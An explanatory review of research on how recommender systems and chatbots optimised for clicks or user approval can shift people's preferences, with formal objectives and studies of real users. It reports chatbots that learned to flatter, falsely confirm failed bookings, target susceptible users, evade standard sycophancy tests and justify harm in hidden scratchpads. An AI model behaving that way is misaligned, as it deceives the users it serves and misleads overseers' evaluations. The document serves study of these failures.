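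The simplest case has two items, at −1 and +1. The average recommendation to someone with taste y is then tanh(ay), a curve that rises from −1 to +1 and is steeper for larger a, so the resting points are the solutions of

y = tanh(ay).

If a is below 1, the only solution is 0, and everyone ends up indifferent between the two items, whatever they liked at the start. If a is 2, there are also solutions near −0.96 and +0.96. A user with a slight liking of 0.1 gets recommendations that average about 0.2, which increase her liking until it settles near +0.96, while a user who starts at −0.1 ends near −0.96.

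(The analysis states that all resting points are stable, but this example contradicts it. At a = 2, a user at exactly 0 would stay there, but the smallest nudge would send her towards one of the ends.)

The system's estimate of the user's taste is correct at all these points. Its assumption that tastes are fixed was wrong at first, but becomes true once her taste settles. An engineer who looked only at prediction errors would conclude that the algorithm had learned what people want.

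When a system has several users, they can also influence each other through it. In one simulation, the system had nearly identical background information about two users with different tastes. When one accounted for only 2 per cent of visits, the system treated her like the other and their tastes became the same. When both visited often, it learned to tell them apart and their tastes stayed different. In another simulation, this time with 100 users, about 70 came to prefer the same item. With a technical adjustment that helps the system learn everyone's preferences, all 100 did.

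This supports the by-product explanation of why users change. The algorithm can split an audience into opposing groups or make everyone alike without planning to do either. The analysis also cites earlier models with similar results, including one by Rossi and colleagues in which less random recommendations made users' opinions more polarised.

### How much depends on the simulated user

The three studies disagree about what recommendations do to people, and this affects even the simplest comparison, a recommender that picks at random:

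| Study | What changes a user's preferences | Effect of random recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Articles from the other side strengthen her loyalty to her own | Some accidental polarisation |
| Carroll and colleagues | She adopts tastes that suit what she expects to see | Tastes stay spread out but drift towards 80° |
| *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* | Each recommended item pulls her towards it | Everyone ends up at the average of all items |

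The last column casts doubt on the idea that random recommendations show how people would develop naturally. If the dynamical analysis is right about users, a random recommender eventually erases all differences between them. A penalty based on that recommender would then reward a system for making everyone's tastes the same. Carroll and colleagues present the random recommender only as an approximation to having no recommender, and their simulation assumes the facts about people that determine how good the approximation is.

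The polarising strategy is just as sensitive. If Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender used it on people whose views move towards whatever they see, the right-wing articles in the second quarter would make left-wing users less left-wing, so they would click less on the left-wing articles in the second half. A recommender trained on such people wouldn't learn this strategy, though it would presumably learn another if that increased clicks.

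None of the three simulations lets users leave, though real people can close an app that keeps showing them things they dislike. In the earlier example, showing a strong-left user ten opposing articles followed by 20 friendly ones produced 16 clicks, compared with 12 from serving her existing taste. If she had a 3 per cent chance of leaving for good after each opposing article, the expected total would fall to 11.9, and the recommender would do slightly better by serving her existing taste.

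## Whether a better objective can remove the incentive

The penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested gave equal weight to users' current, initial and natural preferences, but their simulation could not show whether those weights were right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) takes up this problem. It assumes that designers know exactly what a person wants now, what she would want after any possible change, and how each action would change her, so any remaining difficulty can't come from bad forecasts.

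### A person whose standards can change

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If engineers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

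Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process, which has a single, fixed reward function. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) gives the person a family of reward functions and lets her move between them. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible standards by which the person might judge what happens. A single standard is written θ.
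- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person with standard θ gives to that step.

Influence enters through the transition rule T, because one action can change both the world and the person. A standard here includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues define R_θ as whatever the best available method would learn from the person's feedback while she is in condition θ, so R_θ also reflects her biases and passing urges.

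A policy is optimal by standard θ if it has the highest expected total score when θ is used to score every step, including steps at which the person no longer holds θ. Sometimes one policy is optimal by every standard the person could come to hold. If no policy is, the researchers call the situation "normatively ambiguous".

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his original outlook. He scores its actions as follows:

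| Bob's standard | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob's original self never wants to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while his converted self always wants to see it. No policy is optimal by both selves' standards, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

When a recommender learns from clicks, each score reflects the user's preferences at that moment. The researchers call the total of these scores "real-time reward". Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing Bob conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, which totals 100H − 200. Doing nothing therefore earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but converting him earns more over three (100 versus 30).

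If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist so much that −100 is too mild, a score of −1,000 would still only delay the break-even point to the thirteenth step. Preventing his conversion at every horizon would require a penalty that grows with the horizon, and his converted self could then inflate his own scores in response. The researchers compare this to strategic voting.

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises the arithmetic. It covers a finite DR-MDP in which the person has only two standards, θ₁ at the start and θ₂ after a particular influencing action. Nothing happens by chance, and she can never return to θ₁. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from s and θ. Let s₀ be the initial state and s′ the state just after the influencing action. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

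r̄(π, s′, θ₂) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₁) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that leave her standard alone. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes her.

The proof works because changing her causes a one-off loss, while the gain recurs at every step, so the total gain must eventually exceed the loss. The click example in the first section meets the conditions, since the user's new taste brings in more clicks and lasts. Bob's case does not strictly meet them, because he changes back when the system stops, but the same reasoning works for him. The theorem does not cover people whose old tastes return by themselves, and the "long enough" horizon it requires may be longer than any real system's.

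Real-time reward can even favour a change that nobody wants. Suppose a person's original standard gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while her changed standard gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. She prefers inaction under both standards. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The plan with influence earns more because it makes her easier to satisfy, as her changed self scores both options higher. Defending this result on the grounds that she is now happier assumes that a score of 20 from one self means more than a score of 5 from another. The researchers would rather respect the judgement both selves share, that inaction is better.

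### Why a shorter horizon is no general cure

A horizon of two steps would protect Bob. It would not protect people from clickbait, which can pay off immediately. Suppose a trusting reader gives 1 point to an ordinary news story and 1.5 to a clickbait headline. After one such headline she is disillusioned for good, and gives 0.2 to news and 0 to clickbait. A myopic system shows her clickbait first and then news, earning 3.3 points over ten steps. A system that looks at least two steps ahead, and plans afresh at every step, keeps showing her news and earns 10. Only the myopic system does harm. (The numbers are invented, but the structure follows an example by Carroll, Foote and colleagues.)

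According to the researchers, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may also make other harmful strategies worthwhile, because it gives a system time to benefit from slower kinds of influence. The researchers suggest habit-forming content as a possible example.

A system may also be less myopic than its engineers believe. Suppose it always shows the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It chooses one video at a time, but the length of the session depends partly on what it will show next. Each time engineers retrain it on fresh data, its predictions reflect its latest behaviour, and choosing the video with the highest prediction improves on that behaviour. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this cycle leads to the same policy that reinforcement learning would find for the whole session. The researchers say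 that YouTube was optimising session watch time in 2016. If so, its score covered a longer period than the single video in the Knight First Amendment Institute's account.

### The reluctant poet

Designers could instead score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. The system would seem to have no incentive to change those preferences, since the new ones would never count. This works for Bob, because conspiracy theories always score −100 under his original preferences.

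Optimising for Bob's initial preferences works badly if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns them. The system then keeps him one, and if he recovers, it converts him again. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one. The researchers call this "reward lock-in". They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

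Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that serving people's initial preferences can also change those preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy, and he is doing nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but if he becomes a poet, he will hate it. Every step of life as a poet is a success by his initial standard, so the assistant gets him to write and never stops encouraging him. Each of those steps scores −10 by his new standard, but the assistant would do the same if each scored −10,000, because the new standard has no effect on what it maximises.

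The assistant's objective is for Derek to be a poet, and poets in this example come to dislike poetry. His change of heart is a side effect that earns the assistant nothing in itself. Under real-time reward, the assistant would have left him alone, because that objective counts his misery.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score that standard θ gives to step t, θₜ is the person's standard at that step, and H is the number of steps. The sums are taken over all steps, and the system maximises their expected value. Bob begins with his original outlook, and the reader begins by trusting the site.

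| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t) | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Σ r(θ_H, t) | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | News |
| Initial | Σ r(θ₀, t) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Σ over t and θ of P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × r(θ, t) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
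| Constrained real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t), provided that her standards develop just as they would under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Σ r(θ*, t) for one standard θ* that designers choose | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No sum; every standard must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

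The **final reward** objective gives a system more freedom to manipulate people than any other objective here, though letting people judge in retrospect has some appeal because their views often mature. The system now has an incentive to convert Bob even with a horizon of one step, because the converted Bob judges the conversion. He gives it 100, whereas an unconverted Bob would have given inaction 10, and the penalty of 100 has disappeared. Derek's assistant makes him a poet and then stops at the last step, presumably so that he regains his old ambition in time to judge his career favourably. People who rate a language model's answer after reading it judge in much the same way.

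**Natural-shift reward** weights each standard by the probability that the person would have held it at that time without the system, much like one part of the penalty in the earlier simulation. Unlike initial reward, it allows for ordinary growth. But without the system, Derek would have kept his ambition and the reader would have kept her trust, so in both cases it gives the same bad result as initial reward.

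People's natural development may not be good for them, either. Suppose Bob, left to himself, had a 40 per cent chance of being a conspiracy theorist at any given step. Showing him conspiracy theories would then score 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20 per step, while doing nothing would score 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. The system would therefore convert him, even though he would more likely have stayed as he was.

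Designers would also have to decide what counts as inaction, because a social media feed has to show something. Researchers who study how algorithms amplify content most often compare them with a feed in reverse chronological order, but some use random recommendations or no platform at all. Each baseline gives a different natural path.

The constraint on real-time reward prevents all influence, including the kind people want from a teacher or therapist, and in most of the paper's examples it leaves the system with nothing to do. Myopic reward fails Derek as well as the reader, because Derek dreams of poetry and a first step towards it already looks good to him. Privileged reward works if designers pick the right standard, but picking it was the original problem. If they choose Derek's ambition as the standard, he still ends up miserable.

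**ParetoUD.** The last objective gives every possible self a veto. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total score by standard θ. Among such policies, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other could please one self more without pleasing another less. The system may influence people under this rule. The researchers' example is Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Stuck Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is best, but they all think that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore push Taylor into either career.

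An advantage of the rule is that it never compares one self's scores with another's. But it also gives a veto to selves that only manipulation could produce. Suppose a recommender could teach Bob to check sources, but could also turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would hate those lessons. The rule would forbid the lessons even if Bob had never seen a conspiracy theory. The more selves a system could produce, the fewer actions the rule allows. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only permitted policy, and suggest that people might then ask whether to build the system at all.

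### Cutting out the route through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid ranking people's preferences. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs may be an example, since designers might not be entitled to decide which ones a system should promote. The system should then have no incentive to change those beliefs.

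Starting from a causal influence diagram, they train the system only on effects that take routes around the delicate state. To evaluate an action a, they compare it with a default action ā. They calculate the total reward as if the system had taken a but the delicate state Z had developed as it would have under ā:

U(π, a, Z_ā),

where π is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards.

In the click example from the first section, suppose the default is to show the user items she likes. Showing her the disliked items still loses clicks, but the later rise in her click rate no longer counts, because the calculation keeps her taste where it would have been under the default. The system therefore gains nothing by changing her taste, however long the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, for the class of problems they define, a system trained this way has no instrumental control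 incentive over the delicate state.

A system with no incentive to change people may still change them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate state must be "stable", or unlikely to be harmed by actions not aimed at it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and hear from many sides, but they call proving stability an open challenge. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, the bandit had no incentive to change tastes but still drove simulated users to extremes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that the simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' paper was not stable.

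There is also a practical obstacle. Over more than one step, experiments can't in general measure how much of an action's effect comes through each causal path. Designers would need a causal model of how recommendations change people, which they don't have.

The two groups also define "incentive" differently. For Farquhar and colleagues, a system has an incentive to control Derek's standard only if it could gain by doing so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy changes how his standards develop, compared with inaction, even as a side effect. The path-specific method can therefore remove an incentive in the narrower sense and still leave Derek a miserable poet.

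### Which self has authority

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but any objective that takes only these numbers as input must treat the two cases alike.

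One objection is that the numbers omit things that matter, such as whether the system deceives Bob or whether Diana has asked for someone to push her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that a fuller description could distinguish the cases, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant. Their model also cannot directly record meta-preferences, which Russell had suggested machines might learn. It scores the system's actions but not the change from one standard to another. The argument is therefore strong against a universal formula based on ratings, but weaker against a system that also has information about how people want to change.

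The same paper reviews decades of earlier philosophical argument about changing selves. Parfit held that nobody can judge a life from outside time, because every judgement is made at some moment in that life. Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) doubted that people can choose rationally when the choice will change the basis on which they choose. Richard Pettigrew (2019) thinks they can, by taking a weighted average of what their different selves value. With Bob's numbers, converting him scores higher than not converting him if his conspiracy-theorist self gets more than about 35 per cent of the weight, so the result depends heavily on who sets the weights and how.

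The debate over "nudges", small changes that steer people's choices, is similar to the one over objectives. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by her own judgement afterwards. But a nudge could meet this standard by changing her judgement, and final reward has the same weakness. Pettigrew (2022) therefore proposed requiring her agreement both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends his test from one nudge to a whole policy, and from two selves to all the selves a system could produce.

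Later work has mostly made the question more precise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements change over time, and distinguishes changes an AI system should follow from those it should ignore. Someone's later answers should count if they reflect a well-formed view, but if she has stopped weighing all the information in front of her, designers might do better to keep to her earlier ones. This gives designers a reason to prefer one period over another that doesn't depend on which came first, but it requires them to know why her judgements changed.

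*Constructive Alignment* treats preferences as layered, with passing wants above longer-term commitments. Alice's request for fast food and her wish to be healthy could then both be real, and a system would need a way to choose which layer to follow. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) treats the problem as one of authenticity and argues that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do. On that view, a contented user may still have lost some authenticity, and her ratings may not show it.

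### Whether satisfying preferences is the right aim

All eight objectives assume that satisfying some version of a person's preferences is good for her. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, challenge this assumption for recommenders in general. They argue that researchers commonly present a recommender as a system that estimates what users prefer and uses the estimate to find items that are good for them, which makes preference satisfaction the measure of welfare. They consider this justification defective because the field has no coherent account of how choices, preferences and welfare are related, and because it relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined.

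The criticism also applies to the DR-MDP, because its reward functions are whatever a learning method extracts from people's feedback. A converted Bob's score of 100 shows how he would rate a conspiracy theory, but concluding that he is better off requires a theory of welfare. Khosrowi and Beck call for an interdisciplinary research programme to develop one. Their criticism does not show that preferences are irrelevant to welfare, so a better account might still treat some of them as authoritative.

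Even with fixed preferences, a better objective can have a large downside. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000. Each video has five features that affect how much a user enjoys it and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. If d is the distance between the first five features and her preferences, and q is the distance between the tricks and her weaknesses, she watches to the end with probability e^(−d² − q²). Watching is worth 10 − 100d² to her, regardless of the tricks, and doing something else is worth 0.

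A system that knew everything about its users and maximised completed views got them to finish about 77 per cent of videos, but the average value to users was about −2.4. A system that always chose the video they would most enjoy gave them an average of about +3. This result depends on the assumption that tricks are worthless to users, and on the system knowing their true preferences, which clicks alone can't reveal. Users finished only about 46 per cent of the second system's videos, so a company that earned its money from completed views would lose about 40 per cent of those views by switching to it.

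## Language models trained on user approval

Developers can reward a chatbot for people's approval instead of completed views. They first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it with people's judgements of its replies. A common method is to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers now use other kinds of training data too, but human feedback remains central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

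The judgements have usually come from paid raters, but developers are increasingly interested in ratings from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that these ratings appeal to developers because the data are free, satisfied users are good for business, and the model can adapt to each person.

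A model can get better ratings by answering better or by making the rater easier to please. A user rates an answer after reading it, when the answer may already have changed the standard she judges it by, whereas she clicks on a video before watching it. As with the final-reward objective, even a chatbot optimised only for the next rating may therefore get better ratings by changing its users.

### Flattery, false quality and changed wants

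Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help her prepare a short story for publishers. If she already thinks the story is brilliant, the chatbot can flatter her by agreeing. It can also make a careless edit and call it thorough, in which case she still wants the same thing but wrongly believes she has received it. Or it can persuade her that publication is overrated and that she should write for herself, which changes what she wants to something easier to supply.

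Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Evidence of sycophancy is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot changes what people want. But praise for a user's story may make her more confident that it is good, which counts as a preference shift in the wide technical sense that includes beliefs.

A model can change a user without training having rewarded the change. Praise might leave a user overconfident for years, but if she clicked thumbs-up simply because she enjoyed the praise, her overconfidence did not add to the model's reward.

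### A chatbot trained on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.

The training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only examples marked good or bad. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot. They marked the best-rated sixteenth as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad, and trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from about 128,000 generated situations of four kinds:

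| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals her views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Say the booking succeeded, or put her off the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that she is more likely to try it |

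Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had been almost entirely harmless outside the advice setting. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot learned to flatter. It gave only one reply per conversation, and the user wanted approval from the start, so training rewarded only the pleasing answer. The reply might make a real gambler more eager to gamble, but that would not have increased the chatbot's reward, because the conversation was over.

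False booking confirmations mislead the user about quality. Williams and colleagues cite evidence of this effect in real people from Jiaxin Wen and others (2024), who found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead paid raters about answers to factual and coding questions.

The booking chatbot also learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Someone who no longer wants to travel has little reason to mind a failed booking. The chatbot may therefore have replaced a want that it couldn't satisfy with one that it could. Alternatively, the simulated users may have kept their plans and rated the question well only because it didn't mention an error. Training the chatbot again with simulated users who never change their plans would help to show which explanation is right.

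The advice setting comes closest to rewarding a change in the person. After the chatbot's first reply, another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead with a risky choice, and the simulation decides at random, with that probability, whether she does. If she goes ahead, she has a good experience, which can raise her ratings for the rest of the conversation. Training therefore rewarded the chatbot for influencing her decision. The researchers built in this link between risky choices and higher ratings, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The user also based her decision on one-sided information, so the chatbot may have influenced it without changing what she wanted.

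Williams and colleagues call all this "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in someone's preferences or values. They tried training over up to ten steps, which would give slower influence time to take effect. Training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps.

### Targeting the susceptible few

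Many real users would rather hear a difficult truth about a harmful habit than encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and the others did not. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly.

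The profile matters because it lets a chatbot encourage only the users who rate encouragement above honest advice. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 7. If a chatbot that can't tell them apart encourages everyone, it gains 4 points from each gameable user and loses 5 from each of the others, so its average rating rises only if more than five-ninths of users are gameable. A chatbot that can tell them apart can encourage the gameable users and give everyone else honest advice, which raises its average rating however few gameable users there are. If they make up 2 per cent of users, the rise is only 0.08.

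Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply.

The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In further runs, half of the users were gameable. In one, the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use it. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could identify gameable users only by talking to them. It was less accurate, but 75 per cent of its conversations with gameable users were still harmful, compared with 20 per cent of its conversations with other users.

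Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when every user in training was gameable. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original model. A test is unlikely to show how the chatbot treats the users it targets if it includes nobody like them.

### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety data to every round of training. This barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which made the chatbot look safer than it was.

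The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

The result in the booking setting was more worrying, because it showed that a safeguard against misleading people can push training towards influencing what they want. The filter could stop the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, even though the researchers had told the filter that hiding an error from the user was deception. Once false confirmations no longer counted as good examples, discouraging the user became an easier way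 to get a good rating.

When the researchers gave a trained chatbot a hidden scratchpad for its reasoning, it almost always wrote that its harmful advice was good for the user, so reading the scratchpad was not a reliable way to detect the harm either.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after the paper by Williams and colleagues, OpenAI reported a related failure with real users. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

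OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even if the primary signal is sound, because adding a signal to a weighted sum reduces the relative influence of the others.

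The effect of feedback training is hard to isolate in this episode because the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have played a part.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage patterns. The results suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later described this as the wrong call.

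Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of selection on a small scale. If a new version of a chatbot makes people rely on it more, its usage figures may improve as a result. OpenAI reports no such effect. Its account describes flattery and a reward for replies that users liked, but includes no measurements of whether users' beliefs or wants changed.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that people later regret. But it also lengthens the optimisation horizon, which can make changing a person's standards worthwhile. A user who has learned to expect constant praise may report being very satisfied with it.

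### What flattery does to people's judgement

Experiments with people can show whether flattery changes more than their mood. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models side with users. Their test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the community had decided that the poster was. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these posts.

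The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up one chatbot to flatter users about as much as commercial models do, and another not to. The table shows how people who received sycophantic replies differed from those who did not:

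| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, the differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source significantly affected the results, so labelling advice as coming from an AI may offer little protection.

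Because the researchers assigned people at random, they can attribute these differences to the replies. But everyone received advice, so the comparison doesn't show what people would have thought without any. Part of the gap may have arisen because critical replies made people feel less in the right. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone apologised or how long the effect lasted.

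The experiments show that sycophancy can change people's judgements and intentions as well as flatter their existing views, but they don't show that it changes what people want. Someone who is less willing to apologise may care about fairness as much as before, but now believe she did nothing wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same paper, found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. Users may therefore have judged the conflict by their usual standards while giving less thought to the other person's side.

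Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher, according to the preprint. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on such ratings would therefore reward sycophancy.

It is less clear that the developer would reward the change in the person. People might give higher ratings because they enjoy agreement, or because the reply has convinced them that they were right and so seems accurate. Changing someone's judgement raises the chatbot's ratings only if the second explanation is at least partly true. The experiments don't separate the two, and the researchers chose how each chatbot behaved instead of training it on participants' ratings.

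### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for harmful influence in ordinary use of the company's chatbot, Claude. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

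A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. The rates below come from the paper and a summary by Anthropic, with percentages converted to frequencies.

| Type of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
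|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | A user relies on Claude for moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column also covers conversations with only moderate potential, which is why its figure for action is slightly higher than the rate of severe cases. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development.

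Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by flattering them. For example, users suggested that they were under surveillance, and Claude emphatically agreed. Most of these conversations escalated as users built further claims on each confirmation. Some users went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators.

The study found no confirmed case of distorted value judgement, the category closest to a change in what people want. Sharma and colleagues warn that this doesn't show there were none, because they examined each conversation separately and people may not notice that their values have shifted. Even a rating of severe potential in this category means only that someone keeps asking Claude for moral verdicts. Anthropic emphasises that users seek these replies, and that Claude goes along with users instead of pushing them in a particular direction.

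Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs, often including regret, that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. But it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

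The results for false beliefs matter most for training because approval ratings can reveal influence that people regret, but may miss influence that has changed the views they judge by. But the evidence is only a correlation. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more critical reply.

Good ratings matter for training only if the preference model favours the same behaviour. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the researchers selected those that the preference model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. On these prompts, the preference model did not favour replies that took over people's judgement, as raw user ratings might have,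 but it didn't reliably penalise them either. The test scored single replies, so it can't show whether a chatbot would get more approval over time from users it had changed.

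## What studies of real users have found

Recommenders have had real users for much longer than chatbots, and researchers have run experiments on them that lasted weeks or months. The claim that a recommender changes people because it gains by doing so has four links:

1. Recommendations change what people do.
2. They also change what people want or think.
3. The change makes people easier to satisfy or to predict.
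4. The system chose its recommendations because of that gain.

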